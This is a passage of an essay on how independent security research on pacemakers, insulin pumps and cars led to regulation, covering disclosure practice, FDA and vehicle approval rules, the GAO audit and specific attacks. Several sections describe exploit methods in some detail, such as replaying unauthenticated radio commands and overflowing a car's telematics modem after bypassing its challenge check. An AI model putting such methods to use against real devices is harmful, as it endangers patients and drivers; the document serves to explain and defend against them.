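# How independent security research on medical devices and vehicles became binding requirements, and what that implies for AI

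## How security flaws are reported and how medical devices and cars are approved for sale

Independent security research is the testing of products by people whom the maker neither employs nor commissions. From 2008 on, such researchers showed that a stranger could take over pacemakers, insulin pumps and cars by radio or over the internet. The safety laws for these products were decades old and said almost nothing about deliberate attacks. By 2023, Congress required makers to meet cybersecurity requirements before selling a new connected medical device in the United States. By 2024, similar rules applied to new cars in the European Union and other markets that use the UN's vehicle regulations. The United States still has no such rule for cars. Outside researchers now report flaws in AI systems too, so it matters how their findings became law in these industries and why they did not for cars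 in the United States.

### What a vulnerability is in a pump or a car

A vulnerability is a weakness in a product's software, hardware or communications that someone can exploit to make the product misbehave. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University, handles reports of such weaknesses. Its 2017 publication, *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, defines a vulnerability more formally as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a security policy, "explicit or implicit". Implicit policies matter for medical devices because a patient assumes that no stranger can change the dose, even if no engineer ever wrote that down.

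Suppose an insulin pump receives commands by radio from a remote control. Before delivering a dose, the pump checks that the command has the correct layout, but not who sent it. Anyone who records a few transmissions and works out the layout can build a transmitter that orders a dose, even if every part of the pump is working as designed. The fix is authentication, meaning proof (usually cryptographic) that a command came from the patient's own remote, but a pump already in use may have no way to receive the new software.

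Suppose a car's brakes, engine, locks and radio each have a small computer, all on one internal network. The brake computer acts on any message in the right form, because its designers assumed that only the car's own parts could send one. The manufacturer then adds a mobile phone connection to the radio. An attacker who hacks into the radio from another city can now send messages to the brakes. Engineers who test the radio and the brakes separately may find nothing wrong with either, because the weakness is the path between them.

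Flaws like these can injure people, and they are slow to repair. According to CERT/CC, fixing an embedded device may require new built-in software or even a physical replacement, and neither is likely to come quickly, if at all. In *Security Aspects of Intelligent Vehicle System* (2017), François Guichard, a UN official who worked on vehicle rules, compared a smartphone that had received about 30 software updates before its support ended with a car that had received one. The car could take at most one update every 30,000 kilometres. Switching products is also harder with cars than with software. CERT/CC's 2004 advice to "use a different browser" caused controversy, and CERT/CC remarks that "drive a different car" is harder advice to follow. It also describes makers that have strong safety engineers and compliance staff but little experience of internet security.

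### Three ways to report a flaw

A researcher who finds a flaw can tell the maker privately and let it decide how to respond. The maker may fix the flaw or do nothing, and the public may never hear of it. The researcher can also publish everything immediately, so that users, attackers and the maker all learn of the flaw on the same day. CERT/CC, citing earlier research, holds that neither immediate full publication nor complete silence serves society best.

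Coordinated vulnerability disclosure lies in between. The researcher reports the flaw privately, the maker gets time to prepare a fix, and then the details become public. CERT/CC's *Understanding CVD* divides the process into discovery, reporting, validation and ranking of the report, remediation, public announcement, and installation of the fix. That last stage often depends on people who took no part in the earlier ones, such as a hospital with several hundred pumps or a driver who has to book a visit to a dealer. (Usage varies. Some people reserve the term for arrangements in which the maker alone chooses the publication date. Here it covers any private report that leaves time for a fix before publication.)

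A third party, called the coordinator, often passes reports between the researcher and the maker. CERT/CC has done this since 1988. Its *An Overview of the Coordination Process* describes how staff try to verify a report, decide whether to take the case, contact the maker and start planning publication. The US government had its own coordinator for industrial and medical equipment, ICS-CERT, which is now part of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). A coordinator is most useful when a maker does not answer, when the two sides disagree, or when several companies have built the same faulty component into their products. It cannot force a company to repair anything, but it can put pressure on the company by publishing the flaw.

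Researchers also face a legal risk, because testing someone else's product can look like a crime under anti-hacking law. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide written with the US National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British agencies, recommends that makers offer a safe harbour. This is a promise not to sue people for good-faith research, which means testing to find and correct flaws while taking care to avoid harm. The promise binds only the company that makes it. If someone else sues the researcher, the guide's sample wording commits the company only to making it known that it had authorised the work.

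### Why makers and researchers disagree about timing

Google's Project Zero team, which looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. For more than a decade, researchers at Google had let makers choose the date, reasoning that publishing before a fix exposes users for no good reason. But many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to Google Project Zero (2019). By late July 2025 the team had set the 90-day deadline for 2,131 flaws and published 95 of them without a patch, so makers had fixed 95.5 percent in time, counting a short grace period. The team also argues that secrecy protects users less than it seems to, because attackers regularly find the same flaws on their own.

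This is good evidence that deadlines speed up software companies, but it probably applies less well to a pump. Project Zero argues that publishing an unfixed flaw rarely helps attackers much, because a flaw usually provides only one step of an attack and the other steps take skilled work. The attack on the pump described above has hardly any other steps, so a description of the command layout gives an attacker most of what they need. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing* lists severe effects on safety-critical products as a reason to hold back, and a maker's silence, bad faith or denial as reasons to publish early. Both kinds of reason can apply to the same device.

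CERT/CC has a shorter default deadline than Google. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, it publishes flaws 45 days after the first report whether or not a patch exists, though it moves the date for active attacks or unusually hard repairs. One reason for the policy is that many researchers, without a dependable route to publication, feel they have to go public to make the manufacturer act. Conferences also add pressure, and CERT/CC receives more reports in the months before large security meetings such as Black Hat and DEF CON, which take place in early August.

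Security organizations disagree even about whether to announce that a flaw exists before releasing its details. CERT/CC's advice is "Don't tease", because a skilled person who hears that a feature has a flaw can often find it. In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial of nearly the opposite policy. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it names the maker and the product so that companies that build on the product know to look for a fix. Willis (2025), announcing the trial, argued that a notice without technical details gives attackers nothing they can use. The 90-day window now has critics too, including the security expert Himanshu Anand, who argues in The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* that its assumptions no longer hold.

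### Medical devices: review before sale

None of these practices obliges a maker to build a safer product. That power lies with regulators, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has more of it than most, because it can examine many devices before anyone may sell them. This examination is premarket review. Its basic framework dates from the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, and its depth depends on risk, as FDA's *Medical Device Safety Action Plan* explains:

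- Class I covers low-risk products such as elastic bandages, about half of all device types. Most go on sale without any review.
- Class II, about 43 percent, includes infusion pumps. The maker generally files a "510(k)" submission to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market.
- Class III covers the highest-risk devices, pacemakers among them. The maker submits clinical and other data, and the FDA decides whether they give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective.

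Equivalence alone is a weak test of security. If last year's pump accepted commands from any sender, a new pump that does the same is no worse. Still, FDA reviewers can ask for more than equivalence before a device is sold.

Once a device is in use, the agency relies heavily on reports of injuries and malfunctions. The action plan acknowledges that this approach is limited because someone, often a clinician, has to notice a problem, suspect the device and take the time to report it. A security flaw that nobody has yet exploited injures no one, so it produces no such report. Outside researchers can warn about such flaws.

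The main remedy after sale is the recall, a maker's correction or removal of products already on the market. The word suggests sending things back, but under the definitions in FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)* a correction can be a repair, an adjustment or a new label while the device stays where it is. A software update can therefore be a recall. Makers begin almost all recalls themselves, and they must tell the FDA within 10 working days when they correct or remove a device to reduce a risk to health. If a maker will not act and the FDA finds a reasonable probability of serious harm or death, the agency can order the company to stop distribution and alert users, and can later extend the order to a recall. This is rare. (The numbering is a trap for newcomers: a Class I device carries the least risk, while a Class I recall is the most serious kind.)

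### Cars: the maker's word or the government's certificate

US car regulation relies on self-certification and has no equivalent of premarket review. The National Academies trace the system to 1966, when Congress gave the federal government authority to set minimum safety standards for vehicles and to order recalls. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) now sets the standards and orders recalls, and the maker certifies that its vehicles meet the standards, as NHTSA (2020) restated in a notice on its testing. When a builder of tow-truck bodies complained in November 1971 that there was no record of the department's "approval" of its lamp positions, NHTSA replied that it does not approve vehicles and that the manufacturer is responsible for conformance.

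After vehicles are sold, NHTSA can require a recall if they fail a federal standard or have a safety-related defect. The Congressional Research Service (2021) notes that the agency may also encourage a recall without requiring one. No federal vehicle safety standard covers cybersecurity, so makers have no cybersecurity requirement to certify against, and NHTSA has to treat a hackable car as defective after people have bought it.

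In most other large car markets, by contrast, a government authority tests or inspects a vehicle model and certifies it before sale, under a UN agreement of 1958. In this procedure, called type approval, the authority declares, "after carrying out the required verifications", that a type of vehicle, equipment or part meets a given UN regulation (United Nations, 2016). The authority must refuse approval if the model does not meet the conditions. After approval, the maker certifies that each vehicle it produces is identical to the approved type.

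Under the 1958 Agreement, countries that apply a regulation must accept one another's type approvals under that regulation without further testing. A certificate from Britain's approval authority, for example, counts in every other country that applies the regulation, as the Vehicle Certification Agency's *UNECE Type Approval* confirms. If a product turns out to breach a regulation's technical requirements, the country that approved it must withdraw the approval unless the maker fixes the breach within three months (six at most), and other countries may ban its sale in the meantime. The agreement began in Europe, but according to OICA's *The 58 Agreement* (2015), a question-and-answer paper from the carmakers' international association, a 1995 revision opened it to countries such as Japan, South Africa and Australia. The revision also recognises self-certification as an alternative to type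 approval, but the United States has not joined.

### Guidance, standards, regulations and statutes

Much of the later history depends on whether a cybersecurity demand appeared in a statute, a regulation or guidance. A statute is a law that a legislature passes, and a regulation is a rule that an agency makes under powers from a statute. Both are binding. Guidance is an agency's published advice on how to comply. Under the FDA's regulation *Good guidance practices* (2019), guidance binds neither the public nor the agency, and it may not use words such as "must" or "required" except to describe a duty that already exists in a statute or regulation. A company may choose any other method that satisfies the law.

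Guidance still has some force in practice. FDA staff may depart from it only with good reason and a supervisor's agreement, so a company that ignores it can expect to have to justify itself to a reviewer. But until Congress acted, the FDA's cybersecurity guidance created no legal duty of its own. Device makers' duty to have disclosure programmes comes from Section 524B, which Congress added to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in 2022. Writers sometimes attribute this duty to the FDA itself, as Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) do in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*.

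"Standard" usually means a technical document that experts agree on and companies follow voluntarily, which is how Guichard distinguishes it from a regulation. The US federal motor vehicle safety standards, despite their name, are binding regulations. UN vehicle regulations are also binding, but only in countries that apply them. A new UN regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of the member countries object within six months, and a country can still decline to apply it.

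### Main dates

- 2008: Researchers take control of an implantable defibrillator by radio.
- 2010: University researchers disable a car's brakes through its internal network.
- 2011: A researcher with diabetes demonstrates an attack on his own insulin pump.
- 2012: Congress's audit office reports on the FDA's handling of device security.
- 2014: The FDA issues final guidance on cybersecurity in premarket submissions.
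- 2015: Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4 million vehicles after researchers take over a Jeep.
- 2016: The UN vehicle forum sets up a task force on cybersecurity.
- 2020: The forum adopts UN Regulation No. 155 (R155) on vehicle cybersecurity.
- December 2022: Congress enacts Section 524B.
- March 2023: Section 524B takes effect for new device submissions.
- July 2024: The European Union extends R155 to all new cars.

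## 2008–2012: attacks on implants and insulin pumps, and the audit of the FDA

In May 2008, nine researchers from the University of Washington, the University of Massachusetts Amherst and a Harvard teaching hospital published *Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators* (Halperin, Heydt-Benjamin and colleagues). They were the first team to attack a heart implant by radio, and they knew of no earlier rigorous public test of a commercial one. US surgeons had implanted more than 2.6 million pacemakers and defibrillators between 1990 and 2002, so whether strangers could control them mattered to many people.

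### The defibrillator study

An implantable defibrillator sits under the skin near the collarbone, monitors the heart and shocks it if its rhythm becomes dangerous. A doctor can change the implant's settings without surgery, using a computer called a programmer that communicates by radio with the implant from a few centimetres away.

In a laboratory, the team tested one Medtronic model that had reached the US market in 2003. They used a commercial programmer, an oscilloscope to record signals, and a software radio, which is a general-purpose radio controlled by a computer. The implant and its programmer communicated at around 175 kHz, a band intended for short distances. The researchers worked out part of the protocol by storing invented patient details on the implant and looking for them in the recordings. They never decoded all of it, but for most of what they wanted to do, they could record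 a genuine command and send it again, because the implant did not check who sent it.

The recordings were unencrypted and contained the patient's name, date of birth and medical history, the doctor's phone number and, in real time, the heart signal. With the commercial programmer switched off, the software radio could also change the stored name, reset the clock and turn off all of the device's treatments. The researchers found signs that an attacker could drain the implant's battery by keeping it transmitting, though they did not measure how fast.

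The most serious result involved a test that doctors run during surgery. The programmer orders a small shock, timed to set off a dangerous heart rhythm, and the doctor checks that the defibrillator detects the rhythm and stops it. The programmer's software makes it hard to order this shock by accident while the automatic treatments are off. The implant itself had no such safeguard, and the software radio triggered the shock with all the treatments disabled. Halperin and colleagues concluded that an implant should never rely on the programmer for protection, because an attacker can send commands without one.

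The team did all of this from several centimetres away. They did not try to attack from further away, so the study doesn't show that someone across a street could do the same. They did note that newer implants also used a second band with a longer range, which let a home monitor collect data while the patient slept.

Standard security measures fit badly in an implant. Encryption uses power, and replacing a flat battery means surgery. A secret key keeps out strangers, but it also keeps out an emergency doctor who doesn't have it. The researchers therefore built three "zero-power" defences, which draw their energy from the incoming radio signal and leave the battery alone:

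- A buzzer warns the patient that someone is communicating with the implant. To imitate a human chest, the team buried the prototype under a centimetre of bacon, with ground beef beneath it, and could still hear it from a metre away.
- A small circuit makes the programmer prove that it knows a secret key before the implant switches on its main radio.
- The implant sends a fresh key as a sound through the body. A microphone pressed to the skin picks it up easily, and the patient can feel that it is happening.

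These were prototypes, and the team did not build any of them into a real implant. The key-checking circuit ran only a simplified version of its protocol. Keeping the keys secret also remained a hard problem, because every hospital and ambulance would need access to them, and a key held in that many places may well leak.

William Maisel, the only physician among the authors, was a practising cardiologist with hundreds of pacemaker and defibrillator patients. He had chaired the FDA's advisory panel on circulatory devices and was a consultant to the agency. The paper was more cautious than most computer security papers. It omitted the details needed to copy the attacks, described no scenarios in which an attacker harms a patient, and stressed that no patient was known to have been harmed by such an attack.

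### Jay Radcliffe and his own pump

Unlike the defibrillator study, the next well-known case led to a public dispute with the manufacturer. Jay Radcliffe, a security analyst at IBM who had had diabetes since he was 22, spent months of his spare time examining the insulin pump and glucose sensor he wore. He presented the results at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas on 4 August 2011, after showing them to the Associated Press, which reported them in *Insulin pumps, monitors vulnerable to hacking* (Robertson, 2011).

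*Black Hat Hacker Says Insulin Pump Maker Medtronic Belittles Security Flaw* (Rashid, 2011) reports that the pump carried out commands from any source, nearly the same weakness as that of the imaginary pump described earlier. An attacker needed the pump's serial number and equipment that Medtronic supplied to patients. Radcliffe could not decode the signals from the glucose sensor.

At the conference, Radcliffe withheld the maker's name and the details of his method. The Department of Homeland Security looked at his research and introduced him to the maker, Medtronic, but he said the company then didn't answer his calls and emails (Robertson, 2011, *Insulin pump maker identified after hacking talk*, Associated Press). A Medtronic employee had attended the talk. On 9 August, the company issued a press release assuring customers that the pumps had no valid security problem. On 25 August, Radcliffe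 held a press conference and named Medtronic and four models of its Paradigm pump.

Naming the models put pressure on the company, but he knew it also made attacks somewhat more likely. He told patients to keep using the pumps because the attack was still hard to carry out, though he had switched to another manufacturer himself. "We talk about ethical disclosure, but we don't really talk about ethical response," he said. Marc Maiffret, the technology chief of the security company eEye, told Rashid that Microsoft would have reacted the same way ten years earlier, and that companies new to security research nearly always first blame the researcher or dismiss the finding.

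### What Medtronic and other diabetics said

Medtronic replied that the threat was theoretical. Its new chief executive, Omar Ishrak, told shareholders on the day of Radcliffe's press conference that such hacking had happened only in "controlled settings". The company gave a fuller answer to the patient forum TuDiabetes, which posted it in *Q&A from Medtronic about "pump hack", links to diabetes blogs, more*. Medtronic said it knew of no incident outside a laboratory in more than 30 years of radio links to millions of devices. It said Radcliffe had known the serial numbers and had turned on the pump's wireless feature. It also said a pump that received an unwanted order for insulin would play a series of tones, so the wearer could step in.

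Radcliffe disputed the point about the wireless feature. He told Robertson that users could not turn off the particular function he had exploited. The tones are some protection, but they depend on a wearer who is awake and able to react. One parent, commenting on a blog post about the affair, described using a remote control to give a 13-year-old son extra insulin at night while he slept. (That was another company's pump, which vibrates before a large dose.)

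Scott Hanselman, a programmer who had worn an insulin pump for 11 years, wrote the blog post, *Hackers can kill Diabetics with Insulin Pumps from a half mile away* (Hanselman, 2011). He objected to headlines about lethal attacks from half a mile. He wrote that many pumps had no remote control feature, that many owners of pumps with the feature had never switched it on, and that Radcliffe had not yet hacked a pump wirelessly. Radcliffe emailed to say that he had remotely suspended his pump and changed its settings on stage, and Hanselman added the exchange to the post. Hanselman had a good case against the press coverage, but he had underestimated Radcliffe's finding.

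Several forum users doubted that anyone would attack an insulin pump, since a hacker could make no money from it and anyone who wanted to kill a diabetic had easier ways to do it. Another user worried that the publicity might slow the FDA's approval of new devices, which would hurt every diabetic waiting for one. This second objection seems to me more serious, because a delay would certainly harm many people, while an attack was only a possibility. But it is an argument against slow or clumsy rules, and a much weaker one against requiring new pumps to check who is sending them commands.

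### Barnaby Jack's demonstrations

Barnaby Jack, a researcher at the security company McAfee, soon made it harder to argue that an attacker would have to stand close by. In October 2011 McAfee reported weaknesses in at least one Medtronic Paradigm insulin pump after reaching it with a Windows computer and an antenna, according to MD+DI's *Hackable Medtronic Insulin Pump Leads to Company Probe* (2011).

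At the RSA security conference in San Francisco in early 2012, Jack strapped a pump to a mannequin and made it release what would have been a lethal dose. His antenna was six feet long and worked at about 300 feet, a McAfee executive told the cardiology magazine CardioSource WorldNews for *Hack Attacks* (2012). The executive said a determined attacker could make such an antenna smaller or hide it.

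Jack also told the magazine that pacemakers and defibrillators were "far behind insulin pumps" in security. Medtronic disagreed. In August 2011 it had seen no reason for concern about its pumps, but now it said it appreciated the new information from the security community and was working with outside experts. In 2012 Radcliffe finally met Medtronic officials, sharing a conference panel with the company's chief privacy and security officer, according to the Star Tribune's *Man who hacked into his insulin pump speaks with Medtronic officials*. Medtronic recalled some of its pumps only in 2019. Its announcement of their security flaws that year credited earlier work by Radcliffe, Jack and the academic Nathanael Paul (Medtronic, 2019).

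Kevin Fu, a computer scientist and co-author of the defibrillator study, said in CardioSource WorldNews that most research so far had shown that attacks were possible, not that anyone was likely to attempt them. "The sky is not falling yet," he said. He thought the main obstacle was that responsibility was spread too widely: "the parties with the greatest ability to improve things have the least incentive."

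### From a letter about radio to an audit of the FDA

Two members of Congress had acted by then. On 15 August 2011, eleven days after Radcliffe's talk and ten days before he named Medtronic, Representatives Anna Eshoo and Edward Markey wrote to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Their letter was about the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the radio regulator. As Health Imaging's *Reps request report on FCC oversight of wireless devices* lists them, its five questions asked how the FCC was:

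1. identifying the challenges and risks of wireless implants and other devices;
2. making its regulatory processes for them more efficient;
3. preventing interference with other equipment;
4. overseeing the devices so that they are "safe, reliable and secure";
5. coordinating with the FDA.

Only the fourth question mentions security, and its wording predates Radcliffe's talk. The FDA and FCC's *Joint Statement on Wireless Medical Devices* (2010) had used the phrase "safe, reliable and secure" a year earlier. Markey's office said the hacking demonstration had prompted the request "in part", according to Nafziger's *Lawmakers spooked by insulin pump hack* (2011). Another likely cause was a complaint from the American Telemedicine Association that the FCC was neglecting health care, a connection the trade journalist Brian Dolan made in *Congress: How's FCC doing on mobile health oversight?*.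 Radcliffe's talk probably added urgency and a focus on security to an existing concern about wireless health devices. The device industry called the fears unfounded, according to FDAnews' *Industry Downplays Device Hacking Fears as GAO Mulls Investigation* (2011).

While GAO worked on the request, from August 2011 to August 2012, other federal bodies took up the subject. On 30 March 2012 the Information Security and Privacy Advisory Board, a public-private committee that advises the government on the security of its own computer systems, sent the White House budget office a letter recommending steps on medical device security. In May the Department of Homeland Security issued a bulletin on the risks.

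GAO published the audit as *Medical Devices* (2012), dated 31 August and released on 27 September. Representative Donna Edwards had joined Eshoo and Markey in requesting it, and its main subject was now the FDA. The FDA was a more useful target than the FCC because the FCC deals with radio spectrum and interference, while the lawmakers' letter had acknowledged that the FDA was responsible for the safety of medical devices.

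### How the auditors tested the FDA

GAO counted four laboratory attacks: the defibrillator study in 2008, an academic team's attack that stopped an insulin pump from working properly in 2010, and two attacks in 2011 that changed the dose a pump delivered. To find out whether the FDA had considered such attacks when it reviewed the products, the auditors examined the most recent relevant reviews of one defibrillator and one insulin pump that researchers had attacked. The defibrillator review, from 2001, covered the equipment and software that doctors use to program the device, and the pump review, from 2006, covered changes that let the pump receive data from a glucose sensor. Both products had gone through premarket approval, the FDA's strictest kind of review.

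The auditors then chose eight "control areas" from US and international security standards, each a kind of precaution that a reviewer could reasonably ask about. They wrote the FDA a questionnaire on these areas and checked its answers against the review files. In each area, they considered unintentional threats, such as radio interference or faulty software, separately from intentional ones, such as a stranger sending commands. The FDA said its practice had improved since 2006, so the auditors also examined its 2012 review of a different defibrillator, which no researcher had attacked.

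The table shows where the auditors found evidence that the FDA had considered unintentional threats.

| Control area | What it covers | 2001 and 2006 reviews | 2012 review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software testing | Whether the software works as designed, including its access controls | Some | More thorough |
| Risk assessment | What could go wrong, and how badly | Some | More thorough |
| Access control | Who can give the device commands | Some | More thorough |
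| Contingency planning | What happens when the device fails | Some | More thorough |
| Risk management | A continuing process for finding and reducing risks | None | Some |
| Patch and vulnerability management | How the maker will find and fix new flaws | None | None |
| Technical audit | Records that would reveal unusual activity | None | None |
| Incident response | What the maker will do after a security incident | None | None |

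The FDA had not considered intentional threats in any of the eight areas in 2001 or 2006, and GAO concluded from the 2012 file that it still had not begun to do so.

The findings on access control show how this happened. For the defibrillator, the FDA had relied on the fact that only hospitals and clinics could obtain a programmer, by prescription, and that the radio head had to be within inches of the patient. The 2008 study had confirmed the short range, at least with the equipment it used, but had also shown that an attacker did not need a programmer. For the pump, the FDA explained that there was usually no reason to restrict access beyond a child lock, because the patient was the main user. The maker's tests had found a failure to filter incoming data, but the FDA did not ask the company to correct it.

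FDA officials admitted the gap, telling the auditors that they had not thought deliberate attacks reasonable or likely at the time of the earlier reviews. They had focused on clinical risks, such as whether a defibrillator might make heart failure more likely. They compared the problem to a scalpel, which the FDA reviews for its use in surgery but cannot stop someone from using as a weapon. The comparison is weak because manufacturers can design a pump, unlike a scalpel, to ignore a stranger's commands. The officials also said that the researchers' demonstrations supported the possibility of real attacks, and that they would consider intentional threats in future reviews. This is the clearest evidence from these years that outside research changed a regulator's mind.

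The change was still slow. Reviewers in 2001 and 2006 unsurprisingly ignored attacks that nobody had yet demonstrated. The 2012 review is harder to excuse, because it came four years after the defibrillator study, and a consultant to the FDA had co-written that study.

### Why injury reports could not find the problem

Medtronic and the FDA both pointed out that nobody had reported a real attack. GAO examined how strong this evidence was. The FDA's database of injuries and malfunctions had ten codes that someone reporting a security incident might choose. By April 2012, searches using those codes had found no security problem in any powered implant or similar device.

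But the FDA said that many incidents go unreported, and doctors learn to look for clinical causes. GAO gave the example of a doctor who might report a patient's chest pains and rising heart rate but leave out that someone had recently reprogrammed the implant, because that seemed irrelevant. Even a complete report would seldom show whether a malfunction was deliberate. GAO concluded that security incidents could have happened without the FDA hearing of them or recognising them. The absence of reports was therefore weak evidence of safety.

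After premarket approval, a manufacturer must also send the FDA regular reports that include published findings of defects in its device. GAO read the defibrillator reports for 2008 to 2011 and the pump reports for 2010 and 2011. The defibrillator reports cited articles about radio interference, but neither set mentioned the researchers' attacks. *Medical Devices* (2012), a background note by staff of the House Committee on Science, Space and Technology, called manufacturers "exceedingly slow" to acknowledge the risks publicly.

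### The limits of the audit and its recommendation

Three devices are a very small sample, and GAO said its results did not apply to FDA reviews in general. The auditors had also picked the first two because researchers had already broken into them. The FDA might have asked better questions about other products, but this is hard to believe, because the agency said it had not considered attacks likely.

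The audit also included arguments against hasty fixes. Experts raised the same concerns about emergency access and battery life as the defibrillator study, but two security researchers replied that newer encryption methods used much less energy. Other experts said cost was one reason manufacturers had not adopted those methods. Software updates also carry a risk, since according to the FDA, most software problems in medical devices came from software that the maker had revised after the agency's review.

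GAO recommended that the FDA draw up a plan, with definite milestones, to pay more attention to intentional threats in premarket review, use other agencies' expertise, and improve its monitoring for security problems in devices already on sale. The FDA's parent department agreed. GAO later marked the recommendation as implemented, citing among other steps the draft guidance the FDA issued in June 2013, though manufacturers still had no new legal duty.

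## 2010–2015: attacks on cars, up to the Jeep recall

Tadayoshi Kohno, a University of Washington computer scientist, had co-written the defibrillator study. He and Stefan Savage of the University of California San Diego also led a team that attacked a mass-market sedan. In 2010 the team plugged a computer into the car to see how much of it they could control. In 2011 they took control of it from outside.

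### What an attacker can do from inside the car

Real cars have the same weakness as the imaginary one described earlier. Their dozens of small computers, called electronic control units, share wiring, usually a Controller Area Network (CAN). Every unit receives every message and uses the message's identifying number to decide whether to act on it. The number does not show which unit sent the message, so an attacker who controls one unit can pose as any other.

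The team's first paper was the University of Washington's *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* (2010), with Karl Koscher as lead author. The researchers connected to the car's diagnostic port, a socket that US rules require and mechanics use to run tests and change software. From there they could control the lights, locks and engine, and apply or release individual brakes regardless of what the driver did. They could also load their own code into important units, which let them keep control after unplugging.

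The car had several internal networks, and the team at first assumed that engineers had separated them for security. People in the industry later told the team that the reasons were often bandwidth and ease of assembly. A few units were connected to two networks. By reprogramming one of these units, the team could cross from one network to the other, so an attacker who controlled the CD player could reach the brakes.

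Critics replied that anyone who can get inside a car can simply cut the brake lines. The team called this criticism justifiable in its 2011 paper, *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces* (Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues), and investigated whether an attacker needed to touch the car at all.

### Six ways in from outside

The researchers used two identical cars of a moderately priced model. The maker had built between 100,000 and 200,000 cars of that model that year. They also bought spare media players and phone units, because failed attempts tended to ruin them. For each unit, they copied the software, worked out how it handled incoming data and looked for mistakes. They pursued only attacks that gave complete control of the car's systems.

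They found several that did. The table gives their own rating of the effort each one took to develop.

| Entry point | How the attack works | What people in the car or workshop notice | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| CD with an update file | The player offers to replace its own software | A cryptic message | Medium |
| CD with a doctored song | The song plays normally on a PC but sends commands to the car's internal network | A CD that seems faulty | Medium to high |
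| Workshop tool | An attacker on the dealer's Wi-Fi takes over the device that mechanics plug into cars | Nothing | Low |
| Bluetooth, through the driver's phone | A malicious app attacks the car when the phone connects | Nothing | Low to medium |
| Bluetooth, directly | A nearby attacker guesses the car's PIN | Nothing | Low to medium |
| Mobile phone network | The attacker calls the car | Nothing | Medium to high |

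Some of these attacks could reach many cars. The team turned its workshop attack into a worm that looked for other workshop tools in range and infected them too. Guessing a car's Bluetooth PIN took about ten hours on average, with the engine running, so it was a poor way to attack one particular car. But Checkoway and colleagues calculated that if a thousand suitable cars left a parking garage in a day, an attacker could expect to get into at least one within a minute.

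The phone attack was the most important, because it worked at any distance. The car exchanged data with the manufacturer's call centre over a voice line, using a modem that turned the data into sound. The modem accepted packets of up to 1,024 bytes, but the program that processed them was written for packets of no more than about 100 bytes. A longer packet overwrote the neighbouring memory, and an attacker could build one that made the car run their own code.

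The attack needed more than 300 bytes, which took about 14 seconds to send at about 21 bytes a second. The car hung up after 12 seconds unless the caller had proved their identity by using a secret key to answer a random challenge. Because of a programming error, however, the car accepted certain wrong answers to about one challenge in 256. A laptop could therefore call repeatedly, about 128 times on average by the team's estimate, until the car accepted an answer. The laptop then raised the time limit to 60 seconds, called again and sent the attack, and the car downloaded the rest of the attacker's software over its own internet connection. The team also recorded the final step as an audio file, dialled the car from an office phone and played the file into the receiver from an iPod.

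Once inside a car's computer systems, the researchers made the car post its location on Twitter and send them recordings of conversations in the cabin. They also remotely unlocked the systems that would stop a thief, so that an accomplice with no technical skill could start the car and drive it forwards and backwards. In another test, they sent a single command to two cars more than 1,000 miles apart, and both responded at once. For safety, the command only made the audio systems chime.

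Checkoway and colleagues knew of no real attacks and called mass sabotage of brakes highly speculative. They thought theft and eavesdropping were more plausible because people already had reasons to do both.

### Flaws between suppliers

Nearly all the flaws lay where one company's code met another's. For example, the modem software was sound, but whoever wrote the program that called it had misunderstood how large its packets could be. Carmakers bought software much as they bought mechanical parts, by giving a supplier a specification and accepting the finished component. Often they couldn't see the source code, which suppliers guarded as a trade secret. Nobody was well placed to test how the components worked together, though each supplier could test its own.

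Checkoway and colleagues recommended that cars refuse Bluetooth pairing unless the driver has asked for it, and that they call the manufacturer for data instead of accepting it from anyone who calls. They said none of their recommendations was new. They thought carmakers had not adopted these measures largely because nobody had yet attacked cars, and they compared the industry to PC makers in the early 1990s, before the internet exposed weaknesses that PCs already had.

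### An unnamed maker and a slow repair

The 2011 paper did not name the car or its manufacturer. The researchers withheld the brand and some details to hinder imitators, according to Business Insider's *It took GM 5 years to fix a vulnerability*. Koscher told Softpedia that they also did so because they did not think the industry was ready to produce a quick fix.

The team reported its findings to General Motors and NHTSA in 2010, according to SC Magazine's *Five years later, GM patches OnStar flaw that allowed remote control of vehicle*. A National Academy of Sciences committee on unintended acceleration also received an earlier version of the 2011 paper in March 2011, according to the *FAQ* of CAESS, the two universities' joint car security centre.

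The public learned which car it was only in September 2015, when Wired magazine identified it as a 2009 Chevrolet Impala and reported that the weakness lay in OnStar, GM's emergency and navigation service. The University of Washington's computer science department, UW CSE (2015), confirmed that GM had taken five years to issue a fix to millions of vehicles. In 2011, GM had worked with the phone company Verizon to try to stop OnStar units from connecting to servers other than GM's own, but this failed. An over-the-air update eventually fixed the problem, in late 2014 according to Business Insider or early 2015 according to Softpedia.

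Silence was reasonable at first, because GM could not yet repair the cars quickly and a published attack would have exposed millions of drivers who could do nothing about it. But the case for silence weakened every year, because silence also spared GM any public pressure to finish the repairs. NHTSA ordered no recall. After watching the delay, Koscher came to believe that researchers should go public.

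### The wired attacks of 2013

Charlie Miller, a security engineer at Twitter, and Chris Valasek of the security company IOActive spent nine months working on a 2010 Toyota Prius and a 2010 Ford Escape, with money from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. They presented the results at the DEF CON conference in August 2013. They named both cars and released their tools so that other researchers could repeat and extend the work. In their full account, *Adventures in Automotive Networks and Control Units* (2014), they noted that the university team had released no code and had not revealed the model it studied.

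The Prius and the Ford Escape both had parking assistance, so a computer could turn the steering wheel. Claims Journal (2013) reported that the two researchers could make the Prius brake suddenly at 80 miles an hour, jerk its wheel or accelerate. They could also disable the Escape's brakes at very low speed. They demonstrated this attack from the back seat while the journalist Andy Greenberg drove slowly around an empty car park and found that the brake pedal no longer worked.

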